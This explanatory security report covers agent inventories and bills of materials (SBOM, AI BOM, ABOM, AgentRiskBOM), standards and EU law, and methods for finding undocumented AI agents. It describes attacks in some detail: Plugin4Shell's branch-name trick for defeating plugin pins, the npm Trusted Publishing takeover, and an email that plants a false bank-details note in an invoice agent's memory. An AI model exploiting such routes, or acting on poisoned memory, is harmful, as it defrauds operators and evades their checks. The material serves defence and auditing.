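An add-on installed on a laptop is easier to check, because both the old and the new files are there to hash, but those files can change after a check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a hash from last week may describe files that are no longer there. Even a hash from the start of the session can be out of date. According to Anthropic's notes for November 9, Claude Code sessions running without a user at the screen now reload mods, a kind of extension, when their files change. Claude can also write mods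 itself, and in two of the permission modes these mods now turn on without the user's approval. Brackwater cannot have a released copy of a mod that the agent wrote this morning, so the mod is part of the agent's state. The safest time to check any add-on is when the harness loads it.

The fourth case is the clearest reason to record state as well as version. Suppose Brackwater starts a second copy of its invoice agent to handle the end-of-month load. The older copy once read an email saying that a supplier had changed banks, and saved a note. The two copies have the same version, but they would pay the same invoice into different accounts. According to Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, Claude Code loads memory from earlier sessions when it starts, so a note like this can return in any later session.

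A software update may not undo such damage. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24301, a Microsoft Copilot flaw with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 that combined automatic execution of a prompt with data theft and lasting corruption of the assistant's memory. Fixing a flaw of this kind stops new false notes but does not by itself delete the old ones, so an agent running the corrected version can still have a corrupted memory.

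### Pins, lock files, signatures and provenance

A hash can also control what gets installed. Developers often tell an installer to accept any recent release of a package, which brings in fixes quickly but also brings in a malicious release within hours of its publication. They can name one release number instead, but then they rely on the registry to keep the same files under that number. Pinning by hash removes this reliance because the installer computes the hash of the files it receives and stops if it differs from the pinned hash.

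A lock file applies this to a whole set of packages. It lists the exact release of every package, including dependencies of dependencies, normally with a hash for each. A developer who installs from the lock file next month gets the same files as today. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, a program for agent skills, produces a lock file that also records the result of a security analysis and a trust score for each entry. SkillFortify finds a compatible set for a network of 1,000 components in a median of 27 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle. Anyone can recompute the hash and get the same answer, but the trust score depends on how Bhardwaj chose to weigh the evidence.

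Pinning keeps a component unchanged, whether or not it is safe. A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would never have received the line of code that copied its email. But a firm that made its lock file while the malicious keyv releases were on npm would have kept installing them until someone changed the file. Pinning also blocks fixes. A copy of MCP-Inspector pinned below version 0.14.1 still has the remote code execution flaw that the NSA describes. Someone therefore needs to review every pin from time to time.

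A signature shows who approved a file. The publisher computes it from the file and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed. A signature does not show that the publisher is honest or still controlled the key. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, reduces the risk of stolen keys by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived ones tied to an online identity. Few of these protections are used for add-ons. According to Bhardwaj, OpenClaw's marketplace required neither a signature nor a formal review when he examined it in early 2026.

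Provenance is evidence of who built a component, from which source and how. It is usually a statement, signed by the service that built the file, that names the code repository, the exact commit (a saved snapshot of the code) and the build instructions. SLSA, a framework for grading such evidence, gives higher levels to builds that are harder to tamper with. If someone steals a maintainer's npm password and uploads a file from a laptop, the file will lack the usual statement, and an installer that requires one can reject it. That check might not have stopped the attack on keyv, because the attacker had seized the project's GitHub account and could have built the malicious release from the genuine repository.

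### Plugin4Shell

Anthropic runs a community marketplace for Claude Code plugins from other authors. Each plugin has to pass automated screening, and the catalogue then pins it to one commit by the commit's 40-character hash. If the author later adds something malicious, users should still get the code that Anthropic screened. On September 17, 2026, AIR published a way around such pins and named it Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

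These harnesses did not check that the code they installed came from the pinned commit. When one of them installed a pinned plugin, it downloaded the plugin's repository and told Git, the program that manages the code's history, to switch to the pinned commit. Git also accepts the names of branches, which are movable labels for lines of development, and a branch can have almost any name, even one that looks exactly like a commit's hash. AIR found that when a branch and a commit had the same name, Git used the branch. An attacker who controlled the repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned commit, put other code in it and make it the repository's default. The harness then installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the pinned commit.

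Gemini CLI had the same flaw in a slightly different form. It fetched the correct commit, then tried to switch to it using FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary label for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, Git checked out that branch instead.

The fix takes one line of code. After switching, the harness uses Git to check which commit is in the folder and stops if it differs from the pin. Some build systems already make a stricter check. For example, a recipe on the code server of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) builds a program that connects Codex to code editors. The recipe specifies both the Codex commit and a SHA-256 hash of the source files, so different files would fail the check even if they had the right name.

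The same mistake is possible in an inventory. If Brackwater had copied the pins from the marketplace's catalogue into its records, those records would have listed the approved commit while the attacker's code was running. An inventory needs a hash computed on the laptop from the files there.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four makers in June. Only two of them have released a fix.

| Product | Fixed release | Public notice of the fix |
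|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, dated June 16 | None in the release notes; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0, which AIR checked on August 12 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | None |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on August 4 that it is retiring the program |

The Hacker News, a security news site, reported on September 18 that the flaw had no CVE number and that none of the makers had published a security advisory. A firm that waits for a CVE before acting would have missed the flaw, and reading Claude Code's release notes would not have helped. Most laptops have probably had the fix for some time, because Claude Code had passed release 2.1.288 by early November and Codex had reached 0.170.0 by November 18. Brackwater's invoice agent needs a separate check, because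 its bundled copy of Claude Code changes only when the developers upgrade the kit.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because automatic updates can replace a harmless plugin that is already installed, without the victim doing anything. The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, as a dishonest author, with a stolen account, or after the repository has changed hands. According to AIR, a marketplace could block the branch-name trick by accepting only hosts that refuse branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot were therefore exposed through plugins hosted elsewhere, while for Gemini CLI the host made no difference. AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", but fewer agents must have had a plugin that an attacker could replace this way.

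AIR also makes too broad a claim when it calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". Its reason is that earlier research targeted the model or the agent itself, while this attack targets the marketplaces underneath. But ClawHavoc had filled OpenClaw's marketplace with malicious skills more than seven months earlier, and AIR's own study of hijacked skills was also about how add-ons reach their users. AIR could distinguish Plugin4Shell from those attacks as a software flaw that a maker can fix, but the flaw is in the agent's own harness, and AIR says that only a change to the agent can fully repair it. GitHub also already guarded against confusion between branches and hashes by refusing branch names that look like hashes. Plugin4Shell is notable because four large companies left out the same check, and it may well be the first published case of that.

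Even with the check in place, a pin is only as trustworthy as the catalogue that contains it. In Claude Code, a catalogue can pin a plugin to an exact commit, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a user can tie the catalogue only to a branch or a tag, and the catalogue's owner can move both. Whoever controls the catalogue can therefore replace an approved pin, and the harness will install the new code because it matches the new pin. Some plugins also come from sources that have no commits, which Anthropic lists as zip files, npm packages and folders that a command produces on the user's machine. Brackwater can pin the command that produces such a folder, but it has to hash the folder on each laptop to know what the command produced.

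### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Provenance can fail in a similar way when a name changes owners. Trusted Publishing is an npm feature that lets maintainers release packages without a stored password. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish the package. For each release, GitHub's build service supplies a signed statement of which repository it came from, and npm accepts the release if the repository matches.

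The security company Bloom Security found that npm identified GitHub repositories by name and ignored the permanent ID that GitHub gives each one, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). If a maintainer gave up a GitHub username, a stranger could register it and recreate the repository at the old address. npm would then accept the stranger's releases as if they came from the original maintainer, with no stolen password or key needed.

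Every signature on such a release would be valid, and the provenance statement would be true, because GitHub would have built the file from a repository with that name. A buyer who compared the statement with last year's would see the same name in both, and only the permanent ID would show that the owner had changed. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

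Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages vulnerable to the attack, with over 10 million downloads between them. The count doesn't show how many packages were actually attacked. The download figure is cumulative, and many of the downloads may date from before the packages became vulnerable.

A lock file would have protected firms that already used one of these packages, because a stranger's new release would have had a different hash from the one on file. It would not have protected a firm that accepted an update or installed the package for the first time and so had no earlier hash to compare, and agents do this often. Bloom, which sells protection against such attacks, estimates from its monitoring of dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with Bloom's other figure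 of two or three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or at most about 90 a month. Even at 70 per laptop, agents on Brackwater's forty laptops would install well over 2,000 packages a month.

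## What an agent inventory records and who requires one

When the malicious keyv releases came out in August, firms had to find out which of their agents used the package and whose passwords those agents could read. Comparing version hashes is quick, but somebody must first list the agents. That list is the agent inventory, which records each agent's components, owner and permissions. Brackwater's inventory would have one entry for each of its three agents. It would also have to cover at least 42 running copies, because the coding agent is on forty laptops and each copy can drift separately.

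### Records that people confuse with an inventory

An inventory overlaps with several other records. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what people look up in each.

| Question | Where to look | What Brackwater might find there |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents do we run, in which version, and who is responsible for them? | Inventory | The invoice agent belongs to accounts payable |
| What is this piece of software made of? | SBOM | This release of the harness contains a certain date library |
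| Which models and training data went into this AI system? | AI bill of materials | The model's name, producer and licence |
| Which accounts exist, and what may each one do? | Identity register | The invoice agent's account may read the shared mailbox |
| What happened? | Activity log | The invoice agent queued a payment at 14:02 on Thursday |

Suppliers usually write the SBOM, because they know what went into their product. Each SBOM covers one release of one product. Only the operator can write the inventory. Anthropic can list the packages inside Claude Code, but it doesn't know that Brackwater has built an invoice-paying program on top of it. An inventory entry can link to the supplier's SBOM instead of repeating its contents.

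The identity register and logs that most firms already have do not fully cover their agents. A coding agent normally works under its developer's account, so Brackwater's register would show forty developers and no coding agents. A log shows only what an agent has done, so if the invoice agent can delete purchase orders but never has, the log won't show that it can.

### What an SBOM should contain

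The most widely endorsed list of SBOM fields is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with 17 other agencies from 14 countries on July 29, 2026. It replaces a US list from 2021 and has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

Eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer and licence, identifiers for looking it up in databases, its dependency relationships, its hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its date, its own version number, the name and version of the tool that generated it, the name and version of the file format, and the generation context.

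The hash fields are new, and they let Brackwater check the files on a laptop against the list. CISA asks for a hash of the component's executable file, and an author who doesn't have that file should mark the hash as unknown. Brackwater would have to do this for a hosted model, because it doesn't have the model's file.

The generation context, also new, is the stage of the software's life when the author made the SBOM. CISA's examples are before, during and after the build, the step that turns source code into something a computer can run. An SBOM from any of those stages will omit a package that a coding agent installs later, while it is running. CISA also accepts more specific labels, so Brackwater could scan a laptop while the agent is running and label the resulting SBOM as a runtime scan.

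Besides the fields, CISA sets rules of practice. An SBOM should cover every component, including dependencies of dependencies, whereas the 2021 list required only the top level. Full coverage is meant to let a firm conclude that a newly published vulnerability doesn't affect it if the vulnerable component isn't on its list. That reasoning works less well for agents, because CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, even security-relevant ones such as settings. An SBOM could therefore meet every rule and still omit an AGENTS.md file with instructions for an agent to run a script.

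Authors should also state whether a missing value is unknown to them or withheld. A buyer can then tell whether the supplier has the information and could be pressed for it.

Every new release should come with a new SBOM. The most frequently released harness that Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured had 18 releases a week, so it would need more than 900 SBOMs a year. CISA says that issuing SBOMs so often for cloud software could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests that producers let customers fetch a snapshot through an API when they need one, and it leaves any extra fields for cloud software to later work.

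CISA treats AI systems as software, so the 17 fields apply to them too. It acknowledges that the fields may not cover every component of an AI system, but it adds none for AI and refers readers to separate G7 guidance.

### The G7's fields for AI systems

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported that the guidance came out on May 12, 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), titled *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in English, sorts 50 elements into seven clusters and is meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM. The last column of the table estimates how much Brackwater could fill in for its invoice agent.

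| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Could Brackwater fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool | Yes |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, version, producer, components, data flows and intended use | Yes |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training and licence | In part, but not the hash |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data used for the model | Only what the model's maker publishes |
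| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of hardware | Software only |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy documents and links to known vulnerabilities | Mostly |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime | Yes |

None of the 50 elements is specifically for system prompts, instruction files, memory, add-ons or an agent's permissions. A careful author could still record most of these under other elements, because the one for system components is open-ended, the one for security controls gives access controls as an example, and the one for data flows mentions protocols for communication between agents. But two suppliers could both follow the guidance even if one listed every permission and the other listed none, so a buyer could not compare their lists.

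The guidance suits a company that trains models better than one that runs agents. It has ten elements for datasets, which Brackwater cannot check. It has no element for whether an agent can make payments, even though Brackwater decides that itself.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for how much a system decides on its own. Its members agreed that this could help a firm judge how much damage a compromise might do, and that agents made it more relevant. They left it out, noting that jurisdictions may handle the matter differently, for example through safety requirements. It may well appear in a later edition. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

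### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

Two programs can exchange an SBOM only if both can read its file format. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both international standards.

CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023. It can also list remote services with their addresses, and any file with its hash. It can therefore record most of the invoice agent, including the model's name, the packages, the agent kit and the remote email server. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has sections for AI systems and datasets. One field records whether a system can act without human involvement, which is close to the element the G7 left out. The only possible values for that field are yes, no and no assertion.

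Chu compared his list of fields for agents with CycloneDX. He found equivalents for the names and versions of models, tools and packages, but none for the hash of a system prompt, the hash of an agent's starting memory or a tool's permissions. His finding is a little too strict on prompts, because Brackwater could list its prompt in CycloneDX as a file with a hash, though another firm's software would not recognize the file as a prompt.

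Permissions are harder to record. CycloneDX accepts custom name-value pairs, so Brackwater could add one called "may queue payments" with the value "yes". Another supplier's program would preserve the pair but could not interpret it. Exchanging such information requires agreement on which fields an agent's record should have, and researchers have proposed several.

### Proposals for an agent bill of materials

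Chu's proposed Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) extends an SBOM to models, prompts and tool servers. A valid record must include the model's name and version, the hash and origin of the system prompt, and the name and version of every tool. Other fields cover what each tool may read, write or run, and the date of its last security review. The hash of the agent's memory is optional and covers only the initial contents, so the record would not show a false note that the invoice agent saved later.

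Because operators can't hash a hosted model, Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a key. Brackwater would still have to trust Anthropic to issue an accurate certificate.

ABOM comes with a machine-readable template, a program that checks whether a record follows the template, and 12 small tests of that program. It has no tool that examines an agent and writes the record, and Chu reports no trial on real agents. He also overstates ABOM's value when he writes that attacks like the one through postmark-mcp are structurally undetectable without it. Postmark-mcp was an npm package, so an ordinary SBOM would have listed its name and version, and a firm could have searched for it as soon as Koi Security published its findings. Before then, an ABOM would have shown only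 that the file had changed between two releases, as files do in every update.

The Agent Skill Bill of Materials has a working tool, but it lists only add-ons and tool servers, so a firm needs other records for the model, the memory and the accounts that the agent uses. The tool, Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, reads Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP server settings. It writes the bill of materials as a CycloneDX file, which other software that supports the format can use straight away.

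None of Bhardwaj's seven experiments on SkillFortify tested the bill of materials. The main one tested the scanner on 540 skills that he had constructed, and the scanner caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones with no false alarms. It did worst on malicious skills with deceptive names, catching four of the eight whose names imitated genuine skills and none of the eight whose names collided with those of a company's internal packages. A bill of materials would list such a skill under its deceptive name, just as it would list any other skill.

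The proposal closest to an operator's inventory comes from Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, who argue that existing bills of materials leave out what an agent is allowed to do. Their record has ten groups of fields:

- the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and environment
- the model
- prompts, recorded as hashes
- tools, with their permissions and side effects
- memory and data sources
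- the framework, sandbox and network access
- autonomy, approval rules and emergency stop
- communication with other agents
- logs
- the record's own origin, with links to other bills of materials

An ordinary SBOM still lists the packages, and the record links to it. A small command-line program checks records, compares two versions, scores an agent's risk and suggests controls.

The researchers wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including Cline and AutoGPT, and all 13 fitted the template. They then altered the records in 33 ways, such as adding a tool or removing an approval rule, and the comparison program identified every change. A program that compares structured files should achieve this, because all the changes were to fields it was written to compare. Dutta and Moharir say that they tested only declared changes. If someone at Brackwater gave the invoice agent a new tool without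 updating the record, the program would not detect the change.

Their comparison with rival formats is also weaker than it looks. AgentRiskBOM scored 14 out of 16 for coverage, against 1 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AI bill of materials. But the researchers chose the 16 criteria, which include two features of their own program: a version comparison that shows how changes affect risk, and a score for how well an incident could be reconstructed. They also gave AI bills of materials no points for autonomy, although SPDX has a field for it.

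The researchers' findings about the agents themselves may be more useful. Coding agents averaged 35 out of 100 on the information needed to reconstruct an incident, such as logs, hashes of tool descriptions and control over prompt changes. Agents that answer questions from a store of documents averaged 21. The researchers devised the scoring rules themselves, so the exact numbers matter little, but low scores for both groups suggest that many agents can take actions that their operators could not later account for.

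Several narrower proposals would fill particular gaps. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes a record of what an MCP server presents to the model, including its tool descriptions, risky parameters and any approval steps. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record of a single run that separates the skills on the machine from those the agent could see and those it used. This would help an investigator, but it is partly an activity log. The paper also warns that linking the evidence adds to the overhead of collecting it. Wang and colleagues add that a bill of materials for agents should show connections: which agents can call which tools, what those tools can reach, how memory carries information, and which checks protect important actions. In their example, a web-searching agent hands over to an emailing agent, and a plain list of parts would not show that text from a stranger's website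 can influence an email.

None of these proposals has evidence that keeping such a record helps a firm find a bad component sooner. They are best used as lists of fields to choose from.

### Brackwater's record for its invoice agent

The record below uses fields from several of these lists. All its values are invented, and each hash is cut to its first characters. "Minimum Elements" refers to CISA's list, and "Skill BOM" to Bhardwaj's.

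| Field | Entry | Which lists include it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | Invoice agent; matches emailed invoices to purchase orders and queues payments | G7, AgentRiskBOM |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; a finance systems developer maintains it | AgentRiskBOM |
| Location | One copy, in Brackwater's cloud account | AgentRiskBOM |
| Version | Release 14, November 16, 2026; version hash 9f2c41d0… | G7 and AgentRiskBOM, but without a hash of the whole agent |
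| Model | Claude Fable 5.2, requested by name; hash unknown | G7, ABOM, AgentRiskBOM |
| Harness | Claude Code 2.1.279, inside Anthropic's agent kit | Minimum Elements, AgentRiskBOM |
| Packages | 212, in a lock file with a hash for each; link to SBOM | Minimum Elements, ABOM; AgentRiskBOM links to them |
| System prompt | One file, hash b81d07e2… | ABOM, AgentRiskBOM |
| Tools | Remote email server (descriptions hash 40aa6c19…, server code unknown); purchase-order database; payment queue | ABOM, AgentRiskBOM |
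| Add-ons | None | Skill BOM |
| Permissions | Read the shared mailbox; read purchase orders; queue payments to any bank account | ABOM, AgentRiskBOM |
| Credentials | Account "svc-invoice"; mailbox token renewed every 90 days | AgentRiskBOM |
| Human approval | Payments above £5,000 | AgentRiskBOM |
| Memory | Kept between sessions; 61 notes; copy saved December 4, 2026 | ABOM for starting contents; AgentRiskBOM for type and retention |
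| Logs | Tool calls and payments, kept for 12 months; changes to memory not logged | AgentRiskBOM |
| Last check | December 4, 2026, 06:00; one difference: approval limit was £2,000 at release | None for the whole agent; ABOM dates reviews of single tools |

Comparing the permissions with the memory entry can reveal a problem before an attacker finds it. The agent is allowed to pay any bank account, it stores what it reads in email, and nobody logs what it stores. A false note about a supplier's new bank details could redirect any payment of up to £5,000 without human review. Limiting payments to accounts already on the supplier list, or having a person confirm each change of account, would prevent this.

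The last check found drift because someone had raised the approval limit after release. The record can't show whether that person had permission, but it names an owner who should know. It also gives the time of the check, six that morning, because the agent could have changed since then, for example if the email supplier changed its server at seven.

Two entries contain the word "unknown". Leaving those fields blank would be worse, since a later reader could not tell whether Brackwater had looked.

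### A European standard for makers and operators

Brackwater would have good reasons to keep such a record even if nobody asked for it. The clearest request comes from ETSI, a European standards body, in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow it, and "should" marks a recommendation. The table covers the five principles most relevant to inventories. ETSI calls makers "Developers" and operators "System Operators".

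| Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | Makers, operators and those in charge of data "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets (including their interdependencies/connectivity)". They also need tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets" | Operators "should ensure that a known good state can be restored" |
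| 7. Secure the supply chain | Makers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes" and "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". Operators who choose poorly documented or poorly secured components "shall be able to justify their decision" in writing | Nothing |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Makers "shall document and maintain a clear audit trail of their system design". They "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others | Makers should keep "an audit log of changes to system prompts" |
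| 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations | Makers "shall provide security updates and patches, where possible", and operators "shall deliver these updates and patches to End-users" | Makers should test a major update as if it were a new model |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Operators "shall log system and user actions" | Operators "should analyse their logs"; both "should monitor the performance of their models and system over time" |

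Brackwater only operates its coding agent, but its own developers built the support and invoice agents, so it is both maker and operator of those. It would have to keep an inventory in either role. ETSI doesn't list the fields the inventory needs, so a spreadsheet of agent names and connections might meet the requirement even if it omitted every permission.

The choice between "shall" (required) and "should" (recommended) has some odd results. An operator must keep logs but could follow every "shall" in Principle 12 without anyone reading those logs. Principle 8 only recommends logging changes to system prompts, although Principle 2 requires makers to keep an audit trail that covers prompts. Makers have to release hashes only for model components they give to others, which leaves out hosted models.

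ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026, to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. For companies, a European standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The two lists of SBOM fields are also voluntary. CISA writes that its elements "do not create new requirements", and the G7 group describes its own as not mandatory.

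### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for products with digital elements, including software, that they sell in the EU. The Act as adopted in October 2024 has required manufacturers since September 11, 2026, to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. Its SBOM requirement and most of its other requirements start on December 11, 2027.

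The Act requires a less detailed SBOM than CISA recommends. The SBOM has to cover only a product's top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply and still leave out a library that came in through another dependency, as Log4j often did. Manufacturers keep the SBOM in their technical documentation for the authorities and may choose whether to give it to customers.

Brackwater would have few duties under the Act, even if it were based in the EU. It built the support and invoice agents for its own use and doesn't sell them, so it is not their manufacturer. A company that sells a harness in the EU would normally count as a manufacturer. The independent developer of the free MCP server on the laptops probably would not, because the Act exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The Act may therefore not improve documentation for the components that have the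 least.

The EU AI Act has no general requirement for an inventory of agents. Its closest provisions apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must document the system's software versions and its use of other companies' models and tools, and must design the system to record events automatically. The organisation using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

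As Chu points out, the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include agents as a category. An agent counts as high-risk because of what it does, and paying suppliers and answering questions about orders are not on the list. Brackwater would need legal advice if its support agent decided which customers could buy on credit, because the Act covers credit assessments of individuals. Chu also complains, fairly, that the Act doesn't require logs detailed enough to reconstruct a long series of tool calls. Its rule on recording events is general and applies only to high-risk systems.

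Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and it mentions security of supply only briefly, as part of managing resources. Bhardwaj reads more into the article, writing that it requires these providers to manage supply-chain risk. A bill of materials could help a provider show that it complies, but the article doesn't require one.

Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act. A June summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), still describes the Act's parallel obligations as binding "once in effect". A firm with a high-risk system should check the amended text for the date that now applies.

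For most operators, then, a duty to keep an inventory is most likely to come from a contract, which is also the most likely way to get an SBOM from a supplier. Morgan Lewis expects that the G7 guidance may become a reference point in procurement and vendor contracts. Brackwater could ask for the elements in the G7 guidance, plus a list of permissions, when it next renews its harness licence. It has no contract with the developers of its free packages and add-ons, so it will have to document those itself.

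## How organisations find agents and components missing from the inventory

An inventory can lack a whole agent, such as a script that a Brackwater analyst wrote to summarise supplier emails and never mentioned to anyone. It can also list an agent but omit some of its components, such as an MCP server that a developer added to the coding agent last week. Brackwater has to search all its machines and accounts to find the script, but it already knows about the coding agent and has to examine that more closely to find the MCP server.

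### Scanning machines

A machine scan looks for known programs, the folders and settings files they leave behind, and whatever is running at that moment. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes and tests Agent Detector, an open-source scanner of this kind for Windows. The scanner has a list of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for online AI services. It checks running programs, installed software and extensions, settings files that name MCP servers, and Windows's records of recently used programs. A product like Claude Code leaves traces in all of these places.

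A home-made agent leaves far fewer traces than one with an installer. It may be a few dozen lines of Python, and Windows shows only that python.exe is running. Agent Detector therefore looks for a program that connects to a known AI service and starts shell commands. To test whether it could skip the check for an AI service, Canale and Soulis reran some of their test agents' scripts with an ordinary service, such as PyPI, in its place. A simple rule that flagged any script with an encrypted connection and a shell caught all three of these harmless copies and a routine package installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless programs in the test, and it found all 12 test agents in at least three of five runs.

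The researchers say these scores overstate their scanner's performance, because they had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on the same tests and ran each scan seconds after an agent started. The timing matters because Windows lists a connection by its numeric address. To identify the service at that address, the scanner often relies on the laptop's temporary record of names it has recently looked up. For four AI providers that share their addresses with other websites, this record expired within five minutes, while the agents stayed connected. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, so connections to it stay recognisable, but an agent that used it in short bursts still showed up in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments.

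The scan missed three other test agents entirely. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another ran inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows whose programs don't appear in the Windows lists. The third connected to its model through a relay server that was not among the 184 entries. The scanner also reads settings only from the user's own folders, so it would miss an MCP server that a Brackwater developer had declared inside a project.

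### Network logs, cloud accounts, access grants and code

Network logs record which outside services a firm's machines contact, and a discovery product compares those services with a catalogue of known ones. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and its product cannot discover an application that the catalogue doesn't list. The logs also don't show which program made a connection. If the analyst's script uses Anthropic's models, its traffic looks much like that of the approved coding agent. A model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic, and a laptop at home may not send its traffic through the firm's network.

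Cloud providers let a customer's software list what is running in the customer's account. agent-bom, an open-source scanner, uses this access to look for agents at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and several smaller providers. In an early release, the standard Amazon scan covered agents made with Amazon's own agent service, but users had to request a scan of ordinary virtual machines separately. On Snowflake, a data platform, the same release also searched past commands for any that had created an agent, which could reveal agents set up outside the usual process. A cloud scan covers only the accounts that the firm gives it access to, so it would miss everything in an account that a Brackwater team opened on its own with a company credit card.

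Access grants can reveal agents that run entirely on someone else's machines. Suppose a sales manager connects an outside note-taking agent to her work mailbox. No program appears on her laptop, and the mail travels directly between two outside companies, but the mail service keeps a record of the permission she gave. agent-bom can search Okta and Microsoft Entra, two systems that firms use to manage logins, for accounts that belong to software. This method misses coding agents that use a developer's account. It can also be hard to tell from an account's name whether an agent or an ordinary program uses it.

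A code search can find an agent before anyone runs it. Wang and colleagues collected their 5,399 agent programs by searching GitHub for Python code that loads one of five agent frameworks. Brackwater could run the same search on its own repositories. The search would probably return some abandoned experiments, and it would miss scripts that exist only on a laptop and programs that call a model without a framework.

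The table applies the five methods to four agents at Brackwater.

| Agent | Machine scan | Network logs | Cloud interfaces | Access grants | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, when traffic passes through the firm's network | No | No, it uses the developer's account | No |
| Invoice agent | Only if the scan covers cloud machines | Only if the firm logs cloud traffic | Yes, but perhaps not labelled as an agent | Yes | Yes, if the search includes Anthropic's kit |
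| Analyst's script | Only if it is running or left traces | As traffic to an AI provider | No | Only if it has its own account | Only if the analyst saved it in a repository |
| Outside note-taking agent | No | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

### How many agents companies miss

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that an unnamed Fortune 500 company had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 active on its machines when it turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery feature in August 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company that sells the feature, presented these figures at the start of a keynote that September.

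CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the 17,700 agents were unsanctioned, and it has published no definition of "agent" for this count. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's definition for a similar product as "a combination of a user, a device, and an agent type". By that definition, Brackwater's coding agent would count as forty agents, even though Brackwater approved it once. If CrowdStrike counted copies while the customer counted approved products or projects, many of the 18,000 could be copies of approved agents. A company with 6,000 developers who each use three coding tools would have 18,000 agents if every copy were counted. The agents found included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, all well-known coding products.

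It is also unclear which agents the count includes. The announcement by CrowdStrike (2026) describes an inventory of both running and dormant agents, so some of the 18,000 may not have been in use. But CrowdStrike lists discovery across cloud workloads as "coming soon", so the count may have left out many more agents. CrowdStrike has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing unnamed outside research. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, so the two figures are almost certainly counts of different things.

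The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had also found an unknown agent. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (named by 51 per cent), where a list of installed products is of little use.

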